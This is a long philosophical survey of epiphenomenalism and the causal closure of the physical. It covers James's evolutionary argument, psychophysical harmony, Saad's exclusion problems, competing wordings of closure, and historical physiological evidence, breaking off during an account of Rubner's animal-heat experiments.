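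Koksvik (2006) objects in *In Defence of Interactionism* that if epiphenomenalism is true, the justification of people's judgments about their experiences does not depend on those experiences. Chalmers would deny this, since he thinks that the experience is part of the judgment. But he has to accept the almost equally odd conclusion that when the woman knows and says that she is in pain, her pain justifies her judgment but does nothing to explain why she says it.

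Jackson, the philosopher who had done most to make epiphenomenalism respectable, changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that someone who knew enough about the physical nature of our world could in principle deduce the redness of red, so the knowledge argument fails. Part of his reason is that our knowledge of experience seems to have a causal source. Seeing red leaves a trace in memory, which is why people still know what red looks like when they are not seeing it. This is premise 1, or something close to it.

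Epiphenomenalists can more easily explain knowledge of other people's experiences, provided they can explain knowledge of their own. Jackson imagines reading in *The Times* that the football club Spurs has won. This is good evidence that *The Telegraph* has reported the same result, because both papers sent reporters to the match, even though neither copies the other. Similarly, one can reason from a stranger's scream back to a brain event and from there to a pain, even if the pain did not cause the scream.

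### James's argument from pleasure and pain

Epiphenomenalists also have to explain why consciousness evolved. Natural selection favours traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and an experience with no effects cannot help an animal do either. Jackson replies that Darwin's theory leads us to expect a trait to be either useful or a by-product of something useful. For example, a polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the weight is a by-product of the coat's thickness, which keeps the bear warm. Jackson thinks that qualia are by-products of useful brain processes.

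This answers the question of how useless experiences could have evolved at all. William James had raised a harder question about which experiences evolved. Eating, breathing and warmth generally feel good, and burning, hunger and suffocation generally feel bad. James thought that epiphenomenalists could not explain this. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Pleasure generally accompanies what helps an animal, and pain what harms it.
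2. Natural selection can explain this only if animals with the opposite feelings would have behaved differently.
3. If epiphenomenalism is true, animals with the opposite feelings would have behaved in exactly the same way.
4. So if epiphenomenalism is true, natural selection cannot explain why pleasure accompanies what helps and pain what harms.

If experiences have no physical effects, an animal that found eating agonising could eat as eagerly as its neighbours, because the same brain events would drive its jaws, and it would leave just as many descendants. Calling experiences by-products of brain events therefore does not explain why eating is pleasant instead. The heaviness of a polar bear's coat is also a by-product, but it is a poor comparison because it does not fit the bear's life in any surprising way. A better comparison would be a steam whistle that happened to sound the word "slow"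 whenever the brakes came on. Calling the sound a by-product of the brakes would not explain why it was the right word.

Robinson answers James by distinguishing two kinds of brain system. Sensory systems cause feelings such as warmth and sweetness. A reward system makes the animal repeat or continue whatever activated it. Both kinds affect behaviour, so natural selection can coordinate them, and it will tend to produce animals whose reward systems respond to useful things. Robinson proposes that the word "pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to whatever the reward system causes in consciousness when it makes an animal continue. If he is right, there is no possible world in which pleasure accompanies the events that make animals stop.

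The biological half of this answer is plausible, but the proposal about the word "pleasure" does not answer James's question. If reward events had always caused the feeling we get from a burn, Robinson would have to call that feeling "pleasure", but it would hurt just as much. A definition of "pleasure" cannot explain why the events that make us continue come with a feeling that is good to have.

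### Psychophysical harmony

James's observation is one instance of a wider pattern. Cutter and Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that experiences are correlated with physical states and with one another in strikingly fortunate ways. People generally do what their experiences give them reason to do, such as pulling away from something that hurts. They also generally say true things about their experiences. Someone who says that two patches look alike usually has two similar experiences, even if neither experience plays any part in causing the words.

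One argument against epiphenomenalism starts from possible worlds that are physically identical to ours but have different psychophysical laws. Under some laws people would feel agony when they ate, and under others they would see only grey fog while describing sunsets. An epiphenomenalist has to regard all these laws as possible, and behaviour would be the same under each. If laws that make experience fit behaviour are a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and nothing favours them, then the fit we find is an enormous coincidence. A theory that makes it less of a coincidence is, to that extent, better supported.

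Epiphenomenalists could question the talk of fractions, because nobody knows how to measure the space of possible laws or how likely each one is. They could also say that simple laws are more likely than complicated ones, and that the laws behind grey fog and sunsets would have to be complicated. But simplicity does not help much with pain. A law on which stronger activity in certain neurons brings more intense pain seems just as simple as one on which the same activity brings more intense pleasure, although only one of them is harmonious.

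*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) considers the related objection that experiences without effects are arbitrary. An epiphenomenalist can reply that the brain uniquely determines the experiences, just as a roll of film determines the images on the screen. The paper answers with a thought experiment in which a classical computer circuit replaces part of a brain and preserves its inputs and outputs. If such a circuit could not be conscious, some of the person's experiences would disappear while the brain kept working as before. This does not refute the film analogy, because replacing neurons with a circuit changes the physical state. A psychophysical law can therefore assign different experiences to the new state, much as a different roll of film produces different images.

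Interactionism does not solve the problem of harmony if the law by which pain makes animals avoid things is contingent, as interactionists often assume. There is then a possible world in which pain draws animals towards its source and pleasure drives them away. In that world, animals that felt pain while eating and pleasure while burning would have survived, and selection would have spread those feelings. Natural selection can therefore explain why feelings that cause approach go with food, but not why those feelings are pleasant.

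Mørch, in *Phenomenal Powers*, therefore asks for more than Efficacy. She argues that in every possible world pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad, so no world could contain a pain that attracted people because it felt awful. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, she develops James's argument along these lines. If she is right, natural selection can act on which things feel painful, since an animal that felt pain when it ate would try to stop eating. John Wright (2023), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, thinks her account is incomplete, because it is a self that tries to avoid the pain. He argues that James's argument succeeds only if the self has causal powers too, and that one of Saad's positions needs the same addition.

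Parallelists face the problem in its original form, which Leibniz solved by appealing to God. Overdeterminists must explain both why a pain has effects that suit it and why it shares them with the brain state it accompanies. Cutter and Crummett use harmony to argue for theism. An episode description for Counter Apologetics' *CA95 The Argument from Psychophysical Harmony w/ Dustin Crummett* suggests that harmony may be equally good evidence for some views without a God, such as natural teleology, on which nature tends towards certain ends. It adds that the puzzle arises for all or nearly all views of the mind, and that the discussion starts with epiphenomenalism only for convenience. So harmony is a serious problem for epiphenomenalism, but most other dualists cannot cite it in favour of their own theories until they have explained why pain has the effects it does.

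In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe in a way that results in conscious experience at all. This question comes before all of the previous ones. A psychophysical law yields an experience only if the universe contains the kind of physical state that the law mentions. If the only law for pain linked it to a kind of crystal that never formed, there would be no pain. Schmid's question is not about what experiences do, so giving up epiphenomenalism would not answer it.

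### An exclusion problem about what causes experiences

Saad (2020), in *An exclusion problem for epiphenomenalist dualism*, argues that epiphenomenalism has its own exclusion problem, which concerns the causes of experiences, whereas the original problem concerns their effects. It arises from symmetries of determination and influence that a wide class of physical theories generate.

Newtonian mechanics illustrates how such a problem can arise. Suppose a ball moves along a frictionless track at a constant two metres per second and passes the 10-metre mark at noon. If *x* is its position at one time, its position *s* seconds later is *x* + 2*s*, and a negative value of *s* gives an earlier position. The ball is at 8 metres one second before noon and at 12 metres one second after noon. Anyone who knows its position and velocity at any of these three times can work out its positions at the other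 two.

Under a toy psychophysical law, a pain occurs whenever the ball passes the 10-metre mark at two metres per second. This law yields a pain at noon. If nothing disturbs the ball, two other laws yield the same pain at the same moment: one on which a pain occurs one second after the ball passes the 8-metre mark at that speed, and one on which a pain occurs one second before it passes the 12-metre mark. The same point applies to a whole Newtonian world, including systems as complicated as brains, because in the standard cases the positions and velocities of all the particles at one time, together with the forces, fix their positions and velocities at every other time, earlier or later.

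Three physical states could now be responsible for the pain. Each is nomically sufficient for it, given the laws of motion and a suitable psychophysical law. The state at 8 metres is not an alternative to the state at 10 if it brings about the pain only through the state at 10. But on the law that mentions the 8-metre mark, the earlier state produces the pain directly, and the state at 10 metres contributes nothing. The state at 12 metres is harder to fit into a chain because it comes after the pain, and most people would rule it out on the ground that causes come before their effects. Newton's equations provide no such ground, since they allow any motion to run in reverse. Earlier and later states also depend on each other. If the ball were going to be at 13 metres one second after noon, with the same velocity, it would have to be at 11 metres at noon.

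Saad argues that there is an "interference effect" between solving this problem and using epiphenomenalism to solve the original one. Suppose an epiphenomenalist accepts all three states in the ball case as separate causes of the pain. She then accepts that experiences systematically have more than one sufficient cause, so she needs some other reason to object when an overdeterminist dualist says that a wince has two sufficient causes, a brain state and a pain. Without such a reason, she did not need to give up Efficacy.

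She might prefer to say that only the state at 10 metres causes the pain, while the others are nomically sufficient for it without causing it. This reply is natural, but it implies that a state can determine an event without causing it. An interactionist could then accept all the scientific findings cited in support of Closure and say that the brain state merely determines the wince, while the pain causes it.

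The epiphenomenalist can reasonably respond that a state causes whatever later events it determines, unless it determines them through some intermediate state. This rules out the state at 12 metres as a cause of the pain but still counts a brain state as a cause of the wince that follows it. But she has taken the direction of causation from somewhere other than the equations of motion, and she has also had to assume which of the three psychophysical laws is the real one. Interactionists will ask why they may not make their own assumptions about which of the states that determine a wince really cause it.

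A more radical response is to deny that there is causation in fundamental physics. Bertrand Russell thought that the notion of cause was a "relic of a bygone age", and according to Farr and Reutlinger, many philosophers of physics now agree that fundamental physics has no place for causal relations. One important argument relies on the time symmetry of the laws, but Farr and Reutlinger object that "time symmetry" is ambiguous. Even if the argument works, it is of little use to an epiphenomenalist. If no fundamental physical event causes another, Closure cannot be a fact about fundamental physics, and it is then unclear why physical causes should prevent pains from being causes too.

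How serious the problem is depends on which physical theory is true. In versions of quantum mechanics where measurement outcomes are a matter of chance, earlier states do not determine later ones as they do for the ball, so the three-way competition need not arise in the same form. Saad therefore calls the challenge empirically motivated.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, would separate determination from causation altogether. They distinguish a physical stance, which describes how a system's state evolves, from a causal stance, which introduces asymmetric relations to represent the system's internal mechanisms. They argue that causal descriptions cannot in general be reconstructed from physical ones. On their approach, the ball's later state would not be a cause of anything at noon merely because it determines the earlier one. But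 they draw the distinction to give consciousness a causal role without violating physical determinism. An epiphenomenalist who used it to settle what causes pains would find it harder to insist that pains cause nothing.

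## How the causal closure of the physical should be stated

Epiphenomenalists give up Efficacy to keep Closure, so the wording of Closure matters a lot. Gibb (2015), in *The Causal Closure Principle*, lists nine published wordings and notes that they are not all equivalent.

The word "closure" has a different sense in mathematics, where the even numbers are closed under addition because adding two of them never gives an odd number. As Montero explains in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, the causal principle usually restricts the causes of physical events but leaves their effects open, so a punch in the gut can cause a non-physical pain without violating it. Kim once proposed a stricter version, on which no causal chain crosses the boundary between the physical and the non-physical in either direction. This would rule out epiphenomenalism as well as interactionism, but it is very hard to support,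 because physicists would find exactly what they find now if physical events had non-physical effects that did nothing further.

Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, proposes a test for closure principles. A principle is too weak if non-physical mental causes remain possible even when one adds that mental events have physical effects and that these effects are not generally overdetermined. It is too strong if it makes the premise about overdetermination unnecessary, because the argument then begs the question against dualists. It is also too strong if it goes beyond anything that evidence could plausibly support. Lowe doubts that any wording passes. These are the main candidates, roughly from weakest to strongest:

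| Name | Every physical event that has a cause... | Strong enough for the contradiction? | Begs the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Cause | has a physical cause | No | No |
| Sufficient Cause | has a sufficient physical cause | No | No |
| Every Time | has a sufficient physical cause at each time at which it has a cause | Only if no cause is simultaneous with its effect | No |
| Only Physical | has only physical causes | Yes, even without Non-Overdetermination | Lowe thinks so |

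All four apply only to events that have a cause, since some physical events, perhaps including the Big Bang, may have none.

### From some physical cause to only physical causes

Some Cause is too weak because it allows a physical cause to be only part of what produces an effect. A brain state and a pain might jointly cause a wince, as the anvil and the brick jointly cause the reading on the scale. The wince would then have a physical cause without being overdetermined. Kim's best-known wording, that a physical event with a cause at a time has a physical cause at that time, is too weak for the same reason unless "cause" means "sufficient cause".

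As already described, a brain event can satisfy Sufficient Cause even if it suffices for a wince only by way of a pain. Lowe shows that a dualist can accept that every wince has a sufficient physical cause. Suppose the universe once contained only physical events, and non-physical minds later arose from them by deterministic laws. If we trace the causes of any wince back far enough, we reach a time when they were all physical, and those causes suffice for the wince.

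Every Time closes that loophole unless a brain event can instantly cause a pain and produce the wince through it. Christopher Peacocke argued that a wince with such causes would be overdetermined anyway. He imagined someone pressing a button, which lights a bonfire electrically and also signals a friend to put a match to it at the same moment. The friend's action depends on the pressing of the button, yet the fire is overdetermined. Lowe replies that the button would have lit the fire without the match, whereas the brain event would not have produced the wince without the pain. He is right that this is the relevant difference. A physicalist who relies on Every Time must therefore either deny that causes can be simultaneous with their effects or add, as Saad does, that an entirely physical chain links the physical cause to the effect.

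Lowe also thinks that Every Time goes beyond the evidence. Suppose neuroscientists have good evidence that a brain event 100 milliseconds before a movement is sufficient for it. A dualist suggests that the brain event works partly by causing a mental event, which occurs 90 milliseconds before the movement. Every Time requires a sufficient physical cause at that moment too, and at every other moment between the brain event and the movement. If time is dense, so that there is always another moment between any two, Every Time requires infinitely many causes that nobody has looked for.

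This is less far-fetched than it sounds. The dispute is over whether the brain event at 100 milliseconds produces the movement by physical processes alone. If it does, the states that the brain passes through on the way will be sufficient too, but evidence about one moment cannot settle whether it does. Physicalists need evidence about the whole route from brain to muscle, or evidence that the known physical laws hold inside the brain without exception.

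The principle Only Physical contradicts interactionism even without Non-Overdetermination. Lowe objects that an argument from it has just two premises, one of which interactionists accept, so its proponent merely asserts what they deny. But any valid argument against a view must have a premise that the view's defenders reject, and that premise may have independent support. Gibb states the objection better, as the worry that nobody could argue for so strong a principle without first assuming physicalism. Finding a sufficient physical cause of a wince would not show that the wince had no other cause. Unless physiologists' failure to find special mental forces is reason enough to think there are none, the natural way to exclude a further cause is to appeal to Non-Overdetermination. Only Physical is therefore better treated as a conclusion from Every Time and Non-Overdetermination than as a premise.

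Lowe concludes that the closure principles we have evidence for leave room for interactionism, while those that would exclude it go beyond the evidence. He describes a form of interactionism on which a mental event makes it the case that one physical event causes another, and he thinks this is compatible with purely physical chains of causes. His argument does not show that Saad's version of Closure is too weak, since the contradiction follows from it. Nor does it show that this version begs the question, since the derivation also needs Non-Overdetermination. The remaining objection is that Saad's version lacks support, and whether it does depends on what scientists have found.

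### Chance and circumstances

If physics is indeterministic, some physical events, such as the decay of a radium atom at a particular moment, have no sufficient cause. Montero therefore restricts the principle to physical events that have a sufficient cause, and holds that these have a sufficient physical cause. But if events in the brain are also matters of chance, the restricted principle does not apply to them, and a non-physical pain could be a partial cause of a neuron's firing without violating it.

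The usual remedy is to count a cause as sufficient if it fixes the chances of the possible outcomes. Suppose the physical state of someone's brain at noon gives a neuron a 70 per cent chance of firing. If a pain raised the chance to 80 per cent, the physical state would not have fixed it, and Closure would be false. If the chance is 70 per cent with or without the pain, the pain seems to contribute nothing to it. The exclusion problem therefore arises again for chances, although an interactionist could still say that the pain settles which outcome occurs without changing the chances. Montero mentions the possibility that quantum events are so random that nothing fixes even their chances. This version of Closure would not cover such events either.

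Gibb's survey *Recent Work on Mental Causation* raises, as a deeper issue, the possibility that quantum systems are holistic. Roughly, the state of a pair of particles may not consist in the separate states of the two particles. This would conflict with a principle that all causes are states of the smallest parts of things. But the pair is as physical as either particle, and none of the wordings of closure above requires causes to be small.

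Gibb's own objection to sufficiency, which does not depend on chance, uses the example of a porcelain vase protected from a rock by a barrier. Someone presses a button that blows up the barrier just before the rock arrives, and the rock breaks the vase. If causing is producing, pressing the button did not cause the vase to break, because nothing passed from the button to the vase. Yet the rock's momentum and the vase's fragility would not have been enough if nobody had pressed the button. Gibb concludes that the breaking had causes but no sufficient cause. She calls the button press an enabling event, and suggests that experiences might affect behaviour by enabling physical causes to operate.

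A defender of Closure can reply that a sufficient cause only has to be enough in the circumstances, so the rock was sufficient once the barrier had gone. But a non-physical pain might then be among the circumstances, so Closure must require the circumstances to be physical as well as the causes. Gibb considers a principle much like this, on which everything that causes or enables a physical event is physical. She doubts that anyone could find evidence for it, because a scientist who traced the causes of a movement would find an unbroken physical chain whether or not a mental event had removed an obstacle to the movement.

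### What "physical" means

Defining the physical by reference to physics leads to a dilemma named after Carl Hempel. If physical things are those that current physicists recognise, a particle discovered next week will not be physical, and closure could be false for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. If physical things are those that future physicists will recognise, nobody yet knows what they are.

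A final physics might include experiences. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse of the wave function, in which a quantum system with several possible measurement results comes to have just one. Montero points out that dualists can accept that a final physics will include something of this kind. Experiences would then count as physical because physicists studied them, although they would be just as fundamental as dualists believe. Closure would be true, but it would not threaten anything dualists care about.

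Montero therefore proposes that, in this debate, "physical" should mean "not fundamentally mental". Neurons and undiscovered particles are physical in this sense, provided that they are not fundamentally mental. A pain is physical only if it ultimately consists in, or is otherwise determined by, things that are not mental. Dualists deny something close to this when they say that experiences are not grounded in physical states. The definition fits panpsychism poorly, since on that view even electrons may have a mental aspect, and Montero sets panpsychism aside.

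Montero's definition also blocks a quick argument for Closure. Kim claimed that if Closure were false, a complete physics would be impossible even as an ideal, because physicists would have to go outside the physical world to explain what happens in it. But on Montero's definition, if there were fundamental mental properties that moved matter, physicists could investigate them, and their theory could be complete even though Closure was false. So even a complete physics would not show that Closure is true.

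Tiehen (2022), in *Causation in Physics and in Physicalism*, instead defines the physical by the theoretical terms of physics, which suits his question of how physics in particular could support physicalism. Montero's definition is better for the exclusion problem, because that problem is about whether an experience over and above matter could move matter. With her definition and the earlier corrections, Closure becomes the claim that whenever something causes a physical event, physical causes at that time, in physical circumstances, fix the event's chance through an unbroken physical chain.

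### Whether physics contains causes

Closure is a claim about causes, so it is threatened if fundamental physics contains none, as Russell and his successors argue. Tiehen cites two considerations in support of their view. The first is that the laws are time-symmetric. The second is that in fundamental physics an event is determined by the state of an entire region, including everything from which a signal could have reached the event, whereas we usually think of causes as local events, such as the striking of a match.

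Together, Tiehen argues, these points imply that at the level of fundamental physics, Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle shot in 1963 was no more a cause of President Kennedy's death than the publication of W. V. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" in 1951. Most philosophers who accept this still think that Oswald killed Kennedy. They think causation is real but derivative, and depends on more basic facts in a way that nobody has yet explained to general satisfaction.

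If they are right, physicalists lose some of the evidence they might have offered for Closure, because fundamental physics will contain no instances of physical events causing one another. Tiehen describes a second difficulty, which concerns the physicalist view that causation itself is physical. Physicalists cannot establish this view by arguing that causation would otherwise be epiphenomenal, because the idea of epiphenomenal causation makes no sense. They need a different argument, for example that a purely physical world is simpler. If that argument works for causation, it presumably works for pain too, without Closure. Tiehen acknowledges that others respond differently. Alyssa Ney takes the conflict as a reason to restore causation to fundamental physics, while Haug combines a causal argument based on various sciences with a non-causal one based on fundamental physics.

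Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, go further and argue that Closure cannot even be defined in the language of physics. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, lets one calculate the acceleration from the force or the force from the acceleration. But an engineer changes an object's acceleration by changing the force on it, and can rarely do the reverse. To express this one-way relation, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi replace the equals sign with a symbol from the theory of causal inference. Physicists do not need that symbol. They may need determinism, the claim that physical states and laws fix all other physical states, but Ohmura and Kuniyoshi think Kim was wrong to treat determinism and Closure as the same thing. They construct a model in which determinism is true and Closure is false. The model offers dualists little direct help, because its "mental" causes are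 physical processes under another description.

They are right that determinism and Closure are different claims. Determinism cannot replace Closure in the exclusion problem, because interactionists can still say that a brain state merely determines a wince while the pain causes it. It seems better to keep Closure as a claim about causes and apply it to things that clearly have causes. A physiologist who stimulates a nerve and sees a muscle contract has found a cause, whether or not there is causation among quarks. Closure can be a claim about nerves and muscles, but physicalists must then rely less on fundamental physics to support it.

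### The argument against unicorns

Even if Closure is true and clearly stated, it may not reveal any causal problem for dualism. Tiehen's earlier paper, *Explaining Causal Closure* (2015), compares the case against dualism with arguments that nobody would bother to give. One of them, in the form that Saad gives it, concerns unicorns:

1. Every physical effect has a cause that does not involve a unicorn.
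2. Every event involving a unicorn causes a physical event.
3. Physical events that have causes without unicorns do not also have causes with unicorns.
4. So there are no events involving unicorns, and hence no unicorns.

The argument is valid, and Tiehen and Saad accept its premises, but it does not show that unicorns would be unable to cause things if they existed. The first premise is true only because there are no unicorns. If there were some, they would leave hoofprints in the snow, and those hoofprints would not have sufficient causes of another kind.

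Tiehen thinks that physicalists should see Closure in the same way. They believe that every event is physical, and this alone guarantees that physical events have only physical causes. If Closure is true only for this reason, it would have been false if there had been non-physical pains. Those pains could have caused winces, just as unicorns could have left hoofprints if they had existed. Closure therefore counts against dualism only if it would still have held if dualism had been true. Papineau seems to assume that it would, since he writes that conscious properties would be "epiphenomenal 'danglers'" if they were non-material.

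Physicalists could reply that Closure is a law of nature in its own right and would have held whatever else existed. In Tiehen's analogy, a God who wants Closure to hold in a new world could create only physical events or decree Closure as a law, and would not need to do both. Likewise, a physicalist who believes in both an all-physical world and an independent law of Closure has two separate explanations of the same fact. Tiehen does not think this is impossible, but he asks what evidence there could be for the second explanation when the first already accounts for everything we observe. He thinks the same objection applies to the view that every wince has both a physical and a non-physical sufficient cause. A death caused by two bullets is different, because there may be two wounds as evidence of both.

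So the physicalist faces a dilemma. If Closure holds only because everything is physical, dualism has no more of a causal problem than belief in unicorns. If Closure has an independent explanation, the physicalist has accepted the kind of double explanation that the argument against dualism rules out.

Tiehen argues that physicalists also cannot ignore the question of why Closure is true and simply point to the many physical events with known physical causes. Suppose that every piece of copper we have tested conducts electricity. We could not conclude that all copper conducts if we believed that our samples would have stopped conducting had they been slightly warmer. Similarly, a physicalist who believes that non-physical events, had there been any, would have violated Closure cannot infer Closure from its known instances while leaving open whether there are any non-physical events. Tiehen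 recommends inferring directly that everything is physical, because this best explains why we have found only physical causes. Closure then follows from physicalism, so it cannot serve as a premise in the argument for physicalism. If the zombie argument convinced us that pains are non-physical, we would lose our reason to believe Closure, so we would not have to become epiphenomenalists.

The comparison with unicorns is unfair in one respect. Everyone agrees that there are pains, and we know roughly when they occur, so scientists can look for the causes of the winces that follow them. If they found a complete physical cause each time, they would have evidence that the pain adds nothing to that cause, whether or not pains are physical. Those physical causes would still exist if we later learned that dualism was true. Nobody can study the hoofprints of unicorns in this way. Tiehen's objection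 is much stronger if the evidence for Closure comes from planets and billiard balls, where there may be no non-physical causes only because there are no minds.

Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, offers physicalists several replies. One is that the physical nature of all events entails Closure but need not explain it, since the claim that everything is physical does not mention causation. The physical laws alone might explain Closure. Another is that non-causal double explanations are often harmless. For example, the fact that someone is a philosopher is explained by Tiehen's being one and also by Ney's being one. This example shows that not all double explanations are objectionable, but it does not meet Tiehen's demand for evidence. We can find out separately that Tiehen and Ney are philosophers, and Tiehen's complaint was that we have no such separate access to a law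 of Closure.

### Saad's weaker premise

Saad, a dualist, tries to rescue the argument on behalf of physicalists. He agrees with Tiehen that physicalists need what he calls the right sort of ground for Closure, something that would have made it true even if dualism had been true. Good evidence for Closure is not enough, since we also have good evidence that no effect has a unicorn among its causes, and unicorns do not have a causal problem. It would not help if Closure were necessarily true, because unicorns would not have a causal problem even if they were impossible, as some philosophers think they are.

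Saad doubts that anyone can find the right sort of ground for the usual versions of Closure, which mention sufficient causes. Assuming that physical events would have had sufficient physical causes even if dualism had been true means assuming that non-physical pains would have been redundant or ineffective, which interactionists deny. He therefore recommends a much weaker premise, Influence Closure, on which every physical event that anything causally influences has at least one physical influence. To influence an event is to contribute to it, however slightly.

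Influence Closure has the right sort of ground. Physical events occur in space and time, and any event in space and time that has a cause is at least partly due to the matter around it. Interactionists can agree, because they accept that when a pain moves an arm, the arm itself also contributes to the movement. Physicalists can also explain Influence Closure by saying that everything is physical. Saad argues that this second explanation is harmless, because the two explanations involve no coincidence comparable to a pain and a brain state happening to have matching powers over a wince, which would be surprising.

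Such a weak premise has to work with different partners. Physicalists cannot simply add that no event has both a physical and a non-physical influence, since joint causation is everywhere and seems unobjectionable. Saad proposes this argument instead:

1. Every physical event that anything causally influences has a physical influence. (Influence Closure)
2. Every mental event is a sufficient cause of some physical event. (Mental Sufficiency)
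3. A physical event with a sufficient cause has no other causal influence. (No Redundancy)
4. So every mental event is physical.

The usual argument starts from a sufficient physical cause and rules out any contribution from the pain, whereas here the pain is the sufficient cause, so nothing physical distinct from the pain contributes to the effect. But by Influence Closure something physical does contribute, so the pain must be that physical influence.

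Saad's argument needs some repair because it leaves out times for simplicity. Without them, No Redundancy is false of every ordinary causal chain, because whatever causes a sufficient cause also influences its effect. If we limit No Redundancy to simultaneous influences, we must limit Influence Closure in the same way. Otherwise the earlier brain event that caused the pain could be the physical influence that Influence Closure requires. This change is easy to make, since there is matter around a nerve at every moment.

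Dualists can still escape by accepting epiphenomenalism or overdetermination. Saad is more interested in interactionists who reject Mental Sufficiency. Some say that pains are almost sufficient for their effects, and others say that most pains are sufficient but a few are not. He replies to the second group that physicalists can weaken both Mental Sufficiency and No Redundancy so that they apply only systematically. It would then follow that mental events are systematically physical, and it would be odd if the remaining few were not.

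Some people say that no pain is quite sufficient for its effects. Saad replies that they may be thinking of the wrong effects. An intention to type a word is not sufficient for the word to appear, because the typist also needs fingers and a keyboard. But the intention might be sufficient for its immediate effect, which could be an event in a tiny region of the brain or a change in the probability of such an event. Saad thinks that dualists have no reason to deny this apart from the causal argument, so they should give it some credence. If the argument rules it out, they should become less confident in dualism.

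Interactionists do seem to have such a reason. Whether a neuron fires depends on its own electrical state as well as on what acts on it, so a pain would presumably make a neuron fire only if the neuron were in a suitable state. If "sufficient" means sufficient in the circumstances, the pain may count as sufficient, but No Redundancy is false, since a struck match is sufficient for a flame in this sense although oxygen also contributes. If "sufficient" means sufficient without any help, No Redundancy is plausible, but interactionists have little reason to accept Mental Sufficiency. They can hold that a pain always works together with the brain, in which case the argument does not refute their view.

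Saad also suggests looking for premises between Influence Closure and the usual versions. For example, one might claim that every physical event that has a difference-maker has a physical one, and then require less than sufficiency of mental causes. He leaves most of this work to others, but warns that the more physicalists require of physical causes, the harder it will be to show that those causes would have been there even if dualism had been true.

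## The evidence that the physical world is causally closed

Whichever wording of Closure physicalists choose, they need evidence that it holds in the brains of people in pain, because that is where interactionists think it fails. Physicalists appeal to the history of physics and physiology, measurements of the energy bodies take in and give off, conservation laws, and how much physicists now know about ordinary matter. Much of this evidence comes from places where there are no experiences.

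### From colliding particles to nerve cells

In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001), Papineau argues that physicalism became popular in the twentieth century because of what scientists had discovered about the causes of movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Naturalism* (2007) uses the same history to answer people who suspect that physicalism rests on a commitment nobody has argued for.

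Descartes held that the total amount of motion in the world never changes, and he measured a body's motion as its mass times its speed. Speed has no direction, so a car that rounds a bend at a steady 50 kilometres an hour keeps the same amount of motion. A mind could therefore steer particles in the brain without breaking Descartes's law, as long as it did not change their speed.

Leibniz replaced this law with two others, the conservation of momentum and the conservation of kinetic energy. Momentum is mass times velocity, and velocity includes direction, so anything that turns a particle changes its momentum. Leibniz also thought that particles affect one another only by colliding. When two perfectly elastic balls collide head-on, his two laws fix both velocities afterwards, so a mind cannot affect them. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau credits Leibniz with a physics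 that implied Closure. Leibniz inferred that minds do not move matter, but not that they are physical.

Newton's physics removed this support for Closure. Newton allowed forces such as gravity to accelerate bodies without contact, and he gave no complete list of forces. His followers added magnetic, chemical and cohesive forces, vital forces in living things, and mental forces in creatures with minds. Newton's laws did not rule out a mental force that arose spontaneously whenever someone made a decision.

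By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had accepted that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. As two planets move apart, for example, their mutual gravity slows them down, but they gain as much potential energy as they lose in kinetic energy. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz did much to establish this principle in 1847, and he used it to argue against a life force. Tiehen, in *Causation in Physics and in Physicalism*, quotes a later account of his reasoning. If a life force could briefly remove a body's weight, one could lift the body without doing work and then get work out of it when the weight returned, which would make a perpetual motion machine possible.

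This reasoning excludes only some life forces and mental forces. Papineau points out that a mental force could store the kinetic energy it removed and give it back later, as gravity does. Many people in the late nineteenth century believed in something like this, and the phrase "nervous energy" comes from that belief. Such a force would have to obey strict laws, since otherwise nothing would ensure that it returned the energy. Victorian thinkers worried about what this meant for free will, but a mental force that obeyed laws could still be non-physical.

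Papineau's case for Closure therefore depends on further evidence that there are no such forces. In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb distinguishes two arguments in Papineau's chapter. The first is that forces that once looked special have generally turned out to reduce to a few basic ones. Glue, for instance, sticks mostly because of electrical forces between molecules. The second is that special mental forces would have been detected somewhere in the body, and physiologists who studied nerve cells in detail found no sign of them. Papineau gives more weight to physiology than to physics, and concludes that by normal inductive standards the evidence has "fully established" Closure.

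Physiologists' failure to find a mental force is good evidence that there is none only if their search would probably have found one. They learned much of what they know about nerve impulses from giant axons cut out of squid. A mental force that acts only where there is experience would not have been present in those axons. Physiologists have also recorded from the brains of conscious animals and people without finding anything that called for a new force. But these recordings cover a tiny fraction of the cells, and nobody can yet calculate from physics exactly when each cell in a living brain should fire. The evidence makes large mental forces very unlikely, but it is much weaker against small ones.

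Physiology may also not have been what persuaded philosophers. The blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* describes Papineau's history as necessarily quick and occasionally speculative. Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, recalls that J. J. C. Smart, one of the first philosophers to argue that sensations are brain processes, called his own rejection of non-physical sensations "largely a confession of faith". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the arguments Smart and others published from the 1950s onwards would all fail without Closure. Even if that is right, it shows only that they assumed Closure, which they could have done without knowing much about nerve cells.

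### Measuring the heat of dogs and people

If minds supplied energy to bodies, an animal might give off more energy than it got from its food. In early measurements, animals seemed to do so. In the eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace put a guinea pig in a chamber surrounded by ice and measured its heat by how much ice melted. They compared this with the heat from burning as much carbon as the animal breathed out. The German physiologist Max Rubner later calculated that the guinea pig gave off 31.8 kilocalories, of which the carbon accounted for only 25.4. In 1823 César Despretz won a prize from the Paris Academy for experiments in which respiration accounted for between 74 and 90 per cent of the heat. He suggested that digestion, friction and the movement of the blood supplied the rest.

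Experiments with better methods found no missing heat. Rubner, in *Die Quelle der thierischen Wärme* ("The Source of Animal Heat"), reports experiments on dogs, most of them from 1889 and 1890. For each day, he added up the heat a dog gave to the calorimeter, the heat the ventilating air carried off, and the heat that went into evaporating water. Separately, he used the nitrogen and carbon the dog gave off to work out how much protein and fat it had broken down, and calculated how much heat these should have released.

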